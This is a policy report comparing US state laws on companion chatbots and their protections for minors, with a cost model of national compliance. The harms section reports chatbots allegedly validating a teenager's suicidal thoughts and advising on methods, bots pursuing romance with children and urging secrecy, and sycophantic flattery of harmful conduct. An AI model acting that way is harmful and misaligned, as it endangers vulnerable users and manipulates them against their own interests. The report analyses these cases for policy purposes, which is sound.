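# Do Differing State Laws on Companion Chatbots Make the Chatbots Safer?

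## What are companion chatbots, and why did states begin to regulate them?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a social relationship with a user over many sessions. People use them for company, emotional support, advice, romance or role-play. Congress has passed no law specific to companion chatbots. Since late 2025 a growing number of US states have written their own, which differ on which chatbots they cover, what they require for users under 18, and who may sue when a company breaks the rules. Lawyers and lobbyists call such a set of differing state laws a patchwork.

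### Which chatbots the laws reach

The clearest examples of companion chatbots are products such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, whose makers market them as friends, partners, mentors or therapists and let users shape the character's looks and personality. A bank's customer-service bot also chats in ordinary language, but it answers questions about accounts and has no reason to remember details of the customer's personal life. California's first chatbot law, SB 243, bases its definition on that difference. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, explains that to meet the definition, a system must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship across several conversations. The law exempts customer-service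 bots, internal business tools, video game characters and standalone voice-activated devices.

The word "capable" shifts the focus from how a company advertises a system to what the system can do. OpenAI and Google sell ChatGPT and Gemini as general assistants, but both chatbots speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and tend to flatter, and the committee's staff concluded that they can be companion chatbots too. CalMatters (2025) also named ChatGPT among the products that SB 243 covers. These are interpretations by legislative staff and journalists, and a court could read the definition more narrowly.

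Some researchers also define companion chatbots broadly. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) include any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that campaigned for New York's newest chatbot law, gave practical reasons for a broad definition in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). It said that more young people use general assistants than dedicated companions, and that a teenager who starts by asking about homework may move on to personal troubles and come to treat the answers as a friend's advice.

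New York's legislators took that view. The definition in their October 2026 law, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), covers generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". It excludes a customer-service bot only if the bot cannot talk about anything else. Companies lobby over such definitions because they determine whether a law covers a few niche apps or the most widely used AI products in the country. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) described technology firms trying to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

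### The harms that moved legislators

Accounts of why states began to regulate companion chatbots repeatedly cite two deaths. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after months of intense conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed a wrongful-death suit in October 2024, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and other suits on undisclosed terms, according to Intelligibberish's *78 AI Chatbot Bills in 27 States* (2026). Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His family's complaint alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on methods. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists other cases, including that of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had spent months talking to Character.AI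 chatbots.

Most of what the public knows about these conversations comes from plaintiffs' filings. The committee describes the chatbots as alleged contributing factors, and its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had written one of the bills that the cases helped to advance. Nobody has established how many of these young people would have lived had the chatbot behaved differently. Legislators acted without knowing this, and the transcripts were alarming enough that it is hard to see how they could have waited.

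A second complaint was that chatbots had sexual conversations with children. Reporters found that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots had explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" exchanges with children, as Knox and colleagues recount. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states wrote to 13 AI companies about parents' reports that bots with adult personas had pursued romances with children and told them to keep the relationship secret. One bot, posing as a 21-year-old, tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex.

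Emotional dependence is harder to trace to a single event. Concern about it starts with sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with and flatter its user. Sycophancy arises in training because developers adjust a model according to human ratings, and people rate agreeable answers highly. The California committee cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct 49% more often than human respondents did. People who had talked to a sycophantic system also trusted it more and wanted to use it again. If that is right, the trait that harms users also keeps them coming back, so competition between companies will not remove it. This is probably the best argument for regulating the chatbots rather than leaving parents to choose among them.

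According to the same committee analysis, users report real comfort from companions, especially during stress, loss or isolation. The analysis also describes harm to adults, including a 23-year-old Texan who died after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. Most of the state laws nevertheless reserve their strictest requirements for protecting minors.

Many minors use these products. Knox and colleagues cite Common Sense Media's 2025 estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. The California committee cites a report by Minnesota's attorney general, which it dates to February 2025, for its figures that 24% of teens use them weekly and 11% daily. Both sets of figures are more than a year old and the market is growing fast, so current use may well be higher.

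### From two states to fifteen

New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots, with a law that took effect on November 5, 2025. The law applies to operators, the companies that make a companion chatbot available to users in the state. Operators must remind users that they are talking to a machine and must keep a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and responding to it, usually by referring the user to a crisis line.

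California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires companies to have safeguards. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that was before him at the same time, AB 1064 by Bauer-Kahan, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence or of engaging a child in sexual talk. Under that bill, a company would have had to rule out these harms before offering a chatbot to children. Newsom promised to work on another bill the following year, and Connecticut put a very similar test into its own law in 2026.

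Maine, New Hampshire and Utah also passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. Ten states enacted laws in 2026. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington did so in the spring, followed by Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island and Hawaii. Of these ten, Republicans lead the governments of Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, and Democrats lead the rest. Of the bills themselves, 53% came from Democrats and 46% from Republicans. In Arizona, Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed a Republican's bill.

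Such agreement is unusual in AI policy, and the White House's position partly explains it. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, which discouraged other bills. But in his executive order calling for a national framework, he asked Congress to leave state child-safety laws alone, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Laws protecting children from chatbots were therefore the only AI laws that Republican legislators could sponsor without opposing the White House.

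California and New York, the first states to regulate companion chatbots, passed further laws in 2026. Early that year OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots, but dropped it after other child-safety groups objected. Legislators built on its framework in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10. The law limits the time minors may spend with a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents to signs of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). On October 28 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a ban on a dozen categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) lists among them flattery, encouragement of secrecy, and any suggestion that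 the chatbot is a real person with feelings for the child.

The number of state laws depends on which kinds of chatbot law are included. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted 12 states with companion-chatbot laws at the start of September. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) also covers general chatbot laws and laws on mental-health bots, and in late August it listed 16 laws in 15 states. The laws signed in California and New York in September and October bring that total to at least 18, still in 15 states. More may follow, because legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills during 2026.

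Of the 12 states with companion-chatbot laws, only New York, California and Hawaii had one in effect by September 2026. The other nine states' laws take effect in 2027.

### How a state law binds a chatbot company

Under the US Constitution, states have a general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of people within their borders. They use it to license doctors, inspect restaurants and punish deceptive advertising. A company that offers a product to a state's residents has to follow that state's rules, even if it has no office there. SB 243 applies to any operator with users in California, wherever it is based, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains. The Constitution also limits this power, notably by protecting free speech and commerce between states.

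Enforcement usually falls to the state attorney general, who can investigate a company and take it to court for penalties or an order to change its conduct. New York's 2025 law leaves enforcement to the attorney general alone, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243 also gives injured people a private right of action, which means they can sue the company themselves. They can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The fixed sum helps because emotional injury is hard to value in dollars, and because a lawyer can seek it for each of many users. Families could sue before any of these statutes existed, as Garcia did, but they had to rely on general law and prove that the company had wrongfully caused a death. A private right of action lets them sue over the breach of a specific duty set out in the statute.

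To meet its duties toward minors, an operator has to know which users are minors. Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, such as asking for a birth date, estimating age from a face or checking an identity document. Each law also contains a knowledge standard, which sets how sure the operator must be that a user is a minor before the duties begin. SB 243 protects users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, which gives companies some reason not to ask users their age. New York's 2026 law removes that reason by treating users of unchecked age like children.

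Congress could change all of this, since a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and it comes in two forms. Suppose Congress required a chatbot to remind minors every three hours that it is not human. Washington State has passed a law that will require an hourly reminder starting in 2027. Under floor preemption, the federal rule would be a minimum, so Washington could keep its hourly reminder, just as states may set a minimum wage above the federal one. Under ceiling preemption, states could not go beyond the federal rule, so Washington could require a reminder only every three hours.

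### Three outcomes, and a test for "safer"

The reminder rules also show the choice that companies face while Congress does nothing. For minors, California requires a reminder every three hours, and Washington will require one every hour. A company could follow the strictest state's rule everywhere and remind every American teenager hourly, which is called strictest-state compliance. It could instead remind teenagers hourly in Washington and every three hours in California, which is called state-by-state compliance and makes the product differ by state. Or the cost and confusion of following dozens of different rules could lead companies to ask Congress for a single federal law that replaces them.

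A company might mix these outcomes by applying a cheap rule nationally and an expensive one, such as a time limit, only in the state that requires it. There also isn't always a single strictest state. California's new law relies on audits, parental controls and time limits, while New York's forbids particular kinds of conversation, so a company that wanted to satisfy both laws everywhere would have to combine their requirements.

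Whether any of the three outcomes is good or bad for users depends on whether chatbots measurably behave better or users measurably come to less harm. A weak rule applied in 50 states may protect fewer people than a strong one applied in five. Behaviour is easier to observe than harm. A researcher can pose as a 13-year-old, mention suicide in a hundred conversations, and count how often the chatbot offers a crisis line and how often it carries on regardless. Harm to users matters most, but it is harder to measure because deaths are rare, dependence builds slowly, and both have many causes. A published safety policy or a filed risk assessment is not evidence of either improvement, though it may lead a company to fix something, and the fix should then show up in the measurements.

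Any such measurement needs a comparison. Knox and colleagues define harm from a companion as leaving people worse off than they would be without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Judging a law means comparing chatbots under it with the same chatbots had it never passed. That is hard to do because lawsuits, bad publicity and legislation all reached the companies within a few months of each other. Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would bar users under 18, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243 but also after several suits by bereaved families. We cannot tell from the dates alone which of these led to the company's decision.

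## How much do the state laws differ?

Tobey and colleagues compared 12 companion-chatbot laws and found that all of them require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI system and to have a crisis protocol. The laws differ beyond these two requirements, and a summary can easily hide the differences because two statutes can cover the same topic but set quite different duties. A company that already follows California's SB 243 can still break the law in Washington or Oregon, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

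### Which chatbots, and how many reminders

California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, but Washington's does not. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can keep up a relationship across several interactions, which describes most general assistants that remember earlier chats. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists general virtual assistants among the exemptions, but the bill exempts only stand-alone voice devices, such as smart speakers, and only if they form no lasting relationship with the user.

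Oregon's definition is narrower, because it is based on how a chatbot behaves and exempts more products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026). The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, except for business tools and other narrow uses. New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), is the broadest. It has no relationship test, so it covers a homework helper or a coding assistant that can also chat about something else.

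Washington, Connecticut, Georgia and Hawaii set an hourly interval for reminders to minors, and most of the other states set three hours, according to Gluck and Fryc. The exceptions may matter more than the interval. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* and the Iowa Legislature's *S.F. 2417* let an operator replace the timed reminders with a label that stays on the screen. Connecticut also allows a permanent label, and requires a notice only where a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human. Washington's bill contains neither exception.

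Eight laws from six states show the range:

| Law | In force | "Not human" notice to a minor | Treatment of age | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Nov 5, 2025 | Every 3 hours, as for adults | No separate duties toward minors | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 | Jan 1, 2026 | Every 3 hours, with a reminder to take a break | Operator knows | Injured users |
| Washington | Jan 1, 2027 | At the start and every hour | Operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Attorney general; injured users |
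| Oregon | Jan 1, 2027 | No set interval; break reminder every 3 hours | Operator knows or has reason to believe | Injured users |
| Connecticut | Jan 1, 2027 | Permanent label, or at the start and every hour | Operator knows or has reason to believe | Attorney general |
| New York, 2026 | Jan 1, 2027 | No set interval; chatbot may never pose as human | Operator must check age or treat the user as a minor | Attorney general |
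| Idaho | July 1, 2027 | Permanent label, or at the start and every 3 hours | Operator knows or has reasonable certainty | Attorney general |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 1, 2027 | "Periodically", no set interval | Age signal from device or app store, or everyone treated as a minor | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |

Connecticut's chatbot rules take effect on January 1, 2027, the date that the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) gives beside each chatbot section. Other parts of the act start at different times, some of them on October 1, 2026.

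California may have accidentally left a six-month gap in its protections for minors. The first section of SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, which are the disclosure, the three-hour reminder and the measures against sexual material. That section has no stated effective date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most of the replacement duties don't begin until July 1, according to the chaptered text in the bill record of CalMatters (2026). In between, California would set no reminder interval for minors. Operators would still need a crisis protocol, and they would still owe a notice when a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The duty to determine users' ages has no delayed date either, so operators would have to identify children six months before most of the duties toward them begin. Another bill amending the same section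 may have closed the gap. It was still before an Assembly committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

### How sure an operator must be of a user's age

Washington's duties toward minors begin when the operator knows that a user is a minor, or when the chatbot is directed to minors. Connecticut and Oregon use a broader standard, "knows or has reason to believe". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) suggests that this wording may require operators to consider contextual signals. If a user keeps mentioning tenth-grade homework, an operator would struggle to claim it had no reason to believe the user was a minor.

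Connecticut's hourly notice requirement is stricter than the rest of its law because it applies whenever the user is under 18, even if the operator believes the user is an adult. A company that mistakes a minor for an adult and sends reminders only every three hours has therefore broken the rule. A permanent label avoids this risk because it satisfies the law for users of any age.

Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable methods. Georgia requires this only where the effort is proportionate to the risk that a user will reach sexually explicit features. From 2027, California's SB 1119 requires operators to use the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store sends to the app, or fall back on an age determination made under another state law. An operator that chooses not to determine ages must give every user the protections meant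 for children.

New York's 2026 law defines a "covered minor" narrowly, as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. But its ban on unsafe features applies to every user in the state unless the user is not a covered minor and the operator has checked the user's age by a permitted method. A user's own statement counts only if the user admits to being a minor. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The law will change the product for many adults, because those who decline every method will get the children's version.

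### Four ways to restrict what a chatbot does with minors

The laws forbid similar behaviour, since legislators were reacting to the same cases and evidently read one another's bills. Most cover sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, romance, and pressure to keep talking. The laws differ more in how much an operator must do to prevent these things.

The state laws set different limits on praise. Washington requires reasonable measures against excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". California's SB 1119 requires reasonable measures against praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context. New York bans flattery or sycophancy in a chatbot's outputs, with no qualifier. If a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that an ordinary essay is brilliant, a court in Washington or California would look at what the operator had done to prevent such replies, and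 a single lapse would be weak evidence of a violation. In New York the reply itself may be a violation, though the operator could argue that an isolated compliment is not a design feature.

Most states, including Washington, Oregon and Idaho, list harmful outputs and require operators to take reasonable measures against them. Washington lists eight manipulative techniques, including prompting a child to come back for emotional support, simulating loneliness or abandonment when the child tries to leave, and soliciting purchases to keep the relationship going. Idaho's shorter list includes an outright ban on giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, Idaho also requires measures against statements that sexually objectify the account holder.

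The weakness of this design is that nobody knows in advance what a court will find reasonable. Colorado is the first of these states to try to clarify this. Its Chatbot Safety Act requires "technically feasible" measures against specified sexual content, and "reasonable" measures against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports. On August 11, 2026, the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) proposed rules listing the factors it would weigh in judging both kinds of measures. According to Tobey and colleagues, these include which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and how thoroughly the operator tested, monitored, repaired and documented its system. An operator that had never tested its chatbot with simulated teenagers would struggle to argue that its measures were reasonable, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

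Colorado's rules were still proposals when Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) appeared on August 21. The Colorado Attorney General's Office promised a revised draft by September 23, and its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26, so the office could not have adopted the rules before then. It intends them to take effect with the statute on January 1, 2027, but they bind nobody until it adopts a final text. Even so, Tobey and colleagues expect them to influence courts elsewhere, because no other state has offered comparable guidance.

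Connecticut's list of manipulative techniques follows Washington's almost item by item, but the standard differs. An operator that has reason to believe a user is a minor may not provide a companion to that user unless it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed harms. The act that the legislature passed does not include the much harsher test that Tobey and colleagues report, which would forbid offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of those harms. That test is close to the one in AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Tobey and colleagues may have worked from an earlier draft of Connecticut's act.

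The difference is large. A determined user can get a language model to produce almost anything, so few companies could show that their chatbot was not foreseeably capable of a listed harm, and many would probably have shut minors out. Connecticut's law refers to industry standards without defining them, so it is only as strict as the industry, and doing little may be legal if every large operator does little. The Better Business Bureau, the Partnership on AI and Common Sense Media are all developing voluntary standards, and the ones companies adopt may determine what the law requires.

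**Assessment, defaults and audits.** California's SB 1119 regulates how a company runs its product as well as what the chatbot produces. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children, describe how it evaluated them and which public benchmarks it consulted, and take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it identifies. It must also publish a child safety policy and take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output, including claims to be sentient, expressions of romantic interest, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

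Teenagers will notice the new default settings most. Operators must turn off push notifications and memory across conversations, limit a continuous session to one hour, and limit total use to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may leave memory on if it has effective controls to keep the safeguards from weakening over prolonged use. Operators must let parents of younger children switch the chatbot off altogether. By 2028, operators must also test with children and parents whether people can find and use the controls.

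Independent audits come much later, with the first due by January 1, 2029, or before release for a chatbot launched after that. Audits are then due every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. That delay probably covers most makers of dedicated companion apps, whose products prompted the first lawsuits, and leaves the early audits to the makers of general assistants. The attorney general will receive a summary and may request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The public will see only a high-level summary.

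This law is milder than the version the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July. That version included annual audits, punitive damages, and access to anonymised audit data for outside researchers. It also required operators to alert a linked parent within 12 hours to any substantial risk of harm. The enacted law has none of these provisions. The loss of researcher access seems the most regrettable, because audit data would have been a rare source of evidence on how chatbots treat children in practice.

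**Prohibited features.** New York's 2026 law bars operators from giving minors any of 12 unsafe features. It requires no risk assessment, audit or time limit. The chatbot may not suggest that it is a person with feelings, and this ban extends to fictional characters. It also may not imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or give personal opinions, even when the user asks for them. It may not ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or use information about the user's health or personal matters that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session.

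Read literally, this rules out much of what defines a companion chatbot. It also seems to prohibit a chatbot from playing Hamlet for a drama student or introducing itself as a tutor. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can write rules to clarify the law and can add features to the list. New York's design is the easiest of the four for an outsider to test, since anyone can pose as a child and count the forbidden replies, but companies will find it the hardest to follow exactly.

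### Crisis protocols and penalties

Washington requires operators' crisis protocols to cover eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm, and to include measures that keep the chatbot from describing how to self-harm. Operators there must also publish, on their websites and in their apps, how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. In California, operators must report similar information to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting on July 1, 2027. Colorado's operators must submit annual reports to the attorney general, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* (2026).

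Some states require more if the user keeps talking about suicide or self-harm. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Connecticut, if a user clearly indicates a risk again after the first referral, the operator must refer the user to mental health services in a way consistent with "clinical best practices". The act doesn't define that phrase or the "evidence-based methods" that operators must use to detect risk.

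The penalties vary at least as much as the duties. Under New York's 2026 law, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Losing a trained model could cost a company far more than the fine. Business groups opposed an earlier draft that also let users sue. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that private suits with punitive damages would create "unquantifiable litigation risk", and the enacted version leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Connecticut and Idaho also leave enforcement to their attorneys general.

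In California, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of SB 1119, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost an operator $50 million. Families can't claim SB 243's $1,000 minimum for duties that moved to SB 1119, though it still applies to those that remain in SB 243, chiefly the crisis protocol. Under SB 1119, a child must have suffered actual harm and can recover only actual damages. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

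Users can also sue in Washington and Oregon, but summaries of the laws differ on which states set fixed damages. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart lists California and Washington, while LexBlog lists Oregon and not Washington. Washington's bill doesn't specify an amount. It makes a violation an unfair practice under the state's general Consumer Protection Act, and any award would have to come from that statute.

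### One four-hour conversation in five states

Suppose a 15-year-old girl chats with a companion chatbot from 6 to 10 p.m. one day in October 2027, when all these laws should be in force. The operator knows her age. At 9:15 she writes that she has been thinking about hurting herself.

Washington law requires chatbot operators to give minors a notice when a chat begins and a reminder every hour while it continues. If a minor mentions self-harm, the operator must refer them to a hotline or text line, but it doesn't have to tell their parents.

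Connecticut's timetable is the same if the chatbot could pass for a human. The operator can avoid all the timed reminders by keeping a label on the screen. If her message at 9:15 clearly indicates a risk, she must receive a referral that includes the 988 suicide and crisis line, but a vaguer remark might not trigger this duty. If she raises the subject again at 9:40, the second referral has to meet the clinical standard.

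In Idaho, the operator must show either a permanent label or a notice at six and one reminder at nine. The operator must also refer her to a crisis service, and only the attorney general can act if it doesn't, according to UnGovr's *Idaho*.

New York's 2025 law requires one timed reminder, at nine, and the crisis referral. The 2026 law limits what else the chatbot may do. A reply such as "I'm worried about you" would imply human emotion, so the operator needs an impersonal message. If she has moved on to another subject half an hour later, asking how she is feeling could count as unprompted.

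California's rule is the most unusual because its default limits would stop the conversation before a quarter past nine. The operator must end the session at seven. She could start again after a break, whose length the law doesn't specify, but she would reach the two-hour daily limit well before a quarter past nine. She could then carry on with another company's chatbot, since the daily limit counts only chatbots under the same operator's control.

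If a parent has lifted the limits and she chats until ten, the operator must remind her periodically that she is talking to an AI system, at intervals it chooses. It must also refer her to a crisis service. If it determines that a threat is credible and imminent, it must either notify a linked parent or connect her directly to a crisis line. Some news reports implied a stronger duty to alert parents. An operator that alerts a parent must also tell the girl, and must keep her account and the relevant conversations for at least three years. An operator that connects her to the crisis line instead has no such duty to keep records, unless it learns that she has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer the crisis line.

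On the same evening in December 2026, only California and New York, of the five states, would have laws in force, and each would require a single timed reminder, at nine o'clock. By February 2027, California may no longer require one.

### Do the duties add up or collide?

Two duties are cumulative if a company can obey both by doing more, and they conflict if obeying one means breaking the other. Nearly all the duties in the example are cumulative. An operator could satisfy the notice rules of all five states by showing every American teenager a permanent label and an hourly reminder. It could also combine Washington's broader list of warning signs, Connecticut's second referral and California's direct connection to 988 in a single protocol. This would be more expensive and more annoying than following any one state's law, but it would be legal in every state.

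New York and California have different rules on keeping age-check data. New York requires operators to delete the information they collect for an age check immediately after the attempt, unless New York or federal law requires them to keep it. California requires operators to keep the documentation an auditor needs for as long as the chatbot is in use, plus five years, and New York's exception does not cover audit rules from other states. A company can probably obey both laws by deleting the face scan or identity document and keeping the result, a description of the method and its measured error rate. An auditor could then check the system but could not recheck an individual user.

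The state laws came closer to contradicting each other on chat history. The version of SB 1119 that the committee analysed in July would have put children's chats in an "ephemeral mode" by default and had them permanently deleted within 48 hours. Under that version, an operator could have deleted conversations that a parent, prosecutor or auditor would later want to see. The enacted text restricts how a chatbot uses past conversations instead of requiring their deletion. The limit on memory also exempts information necessary for the child's safety, so a California operator may still notice that a teenager has sounded worse every night for a week.

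New York's law has no such exemption. If the girl returns the following evening and writes that she feels the same as yesterday, the chatbot may not use what she disclosed yesterday. It can still respond to a new mention of self-harm, so an operator can obey both New York laws by treating each session as the first. But this approach will miss some of the risk, which often builds over several days. Arguably, the ban applies only to the chatbot's replies and leaves a separate monitoring system free to look further back, but the law's text is unclear on this.

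The memory rule also makes it harder to offer a single product nationwide. To make Connecticut's second referral, an operator must know that it has already referred the user once, and because the act sets no time limit, the first referral may have happened weeks earlier. An operator that applied New York's rule in every state could not look that up under its own policy. It could avoid the problem by giving every user the clinical-standard referral the first time. But Oregon's, Georgia's and Colorado's escalation procedures for repeated signs of crisis would be harder to satisfy this way, because they call for a stronger response as the signs accumulate.

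None of this forces an operator to break one state's law to obey another's. The Washington, Connecticut, California and New York laws all apply to users in the state, and New York's expressly excludes a user who is physically elsewhere. A Connecticut teenager taking a train to Manhattan comes under New York's rules at the state line. A company that wants to follow each state's rules separately therefore has to know where its users are as well as how old they are. A company that wants to offer the same product everywhere has to handle memory in a way that satisfies both New York and the states that require escalation. New York's attorney general could make that much easier with a regulation exempting safety monitoring from the 12-hour limit.

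## When does one state's rule become national practice?

A strict state rule can reach users in other states in two ways. A company may apply it to everyone because a single product is simpler to run, or other legislatures may copy it until the company has little choice. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls these the de facto and de jure effects. A copied law protects users more reliably, since a company can withdraw a voluntary protection whenever its costs change.

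### The California effect

The theory of the California effect began with car exhaust limits, which California has often set tighter than the federal government has. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described how such rules spread from strict places to lax ones. He argued that firms already bound by a strict rule in one place lobbied for the same rule in others, because a company that has paid to comply gains if its local rivals have to pay too. As Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects*, this differs from the usual explanation, which is that carmakers build the California car for the whole country because they find it too expensive to build a separate model for California.

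The evidence suggests that the California effect is real for some products but isn't a general rule of state regulation. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) studied the pollution control costs that states' rules imposed from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (2012) found better support for the effect in developing countries that export cars to places with tighter emission standards.

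### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the European Union sets standards for much of the world without negotiating them. Her *Exporting Standards* (2014) lists five conditions for this: market size, regulatory capacity, a preference for strict rules, inelastic targets and non-divisibility.

Market size matters because a company can leave a place with strict rules, and it has less reason to stay if it sells little there. Europe's rules on recycling old cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost nothing there, while Korean and Japanese makers adjusted. California is probably a large enough market to make chatbot companies adjust. Anthropic (2025) found that the state accounted for 25.3% of US use of its assistant Claude, against 9.3% for New York and 6.7% for Texas. Teenagers' use of companion apps may be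 spread differently across states, but Idaho alone could hardly change national practice.

Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. States have less of it than the EU, since enforcement often rests with one attorney general's office with many other duties. A state must also prefer strict rules, because a lax rule requires no change that companies could extend to other states.

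A target of regulation is inelastic if it can't easily move out of the regulator's reach. Capital and shipping are elastic, because investors can move their money and shipping companies can register their ships in another country. Chatbot users are less elastic. A teenager in California won't move to Nevada to get longer chatbot sessions, though she may use software that makes her phone appear to be there.

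Non-divisibility means that a company cannot sensibly treat a place with stricter rules differently from the rest, and Bradford gives three reasons for it. The reason may be legal, as when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which ended the deal everywhere even though American authorities had cleared it. It may be technical, as when Google struggled to separate its European data collection from the rest. Or it may be economic, as when Dow Chemical chose to make all its products comply with Europe's chemical rules. Technical obstacles can disappear, because companies have a reason to invest in removing them.

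Bradford also lists things that companies divide easily, such as minimum wages, DVD releases and car emissions. Carmakers now use different technology to meet different regions' standards, so car emissions, the textbook example of the California effect, no longer fit the theory very well. For chatbots, California meets the other conditions reasonably well, and the outcome probably depends on how divisible the product is.

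### The company's sum

For Frankenreiter, non-divisibility is a matter of comparing costs. A company applies the strict rule everywhere only if it saves more by treating all customers alike than it spends on complying where no law requires it. Siegmann and Anderljung add the cost of working out where customers are and of getting this wrong. Putting the two together, a company that has decided to stay in the strict states should apply their rule nationally if:

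profit forgone outside the strict states < cost of separate versions + expected liability from misplaced users

Let *N* be the number of users the rule protects and *s* the share of them in strict states. Let *c* be the yearly profit the company loses per user by applying the rule, *V* the yearly cost of separate versions, *m* the share of strict-state users whom the company wrongly places elsewhere, and *p* the legal cost it expects for each of those. The condition becomes:

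(1 − *s*) × *N* × *c* < *V* + *s* × *N* × *m* × *p*

The cost of designing the compliant version is on neither side, because the company must pay it anyway to stay in the strict states.

California's default limit for minors is two hours a day. The example below assumes that no other state has a default limit. All its figures are hypothetical, though California's share is close to Anthropic's figure.

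| | Large general assistant | Small companion app |
|---|---|---|
| US users under 18 | 8 million | 40,000 |
| Share in California | 25% | 25% |
| Profit lost per user per year | $4 | $10 |
| Yearly cost of separate versions | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Californians wrongly placed elsewhere | 1% | 3% |
| Expected legal cost for each | $50 | $50 |
| **Profit forgone outside California** | **$24 million** | **$300,000** |
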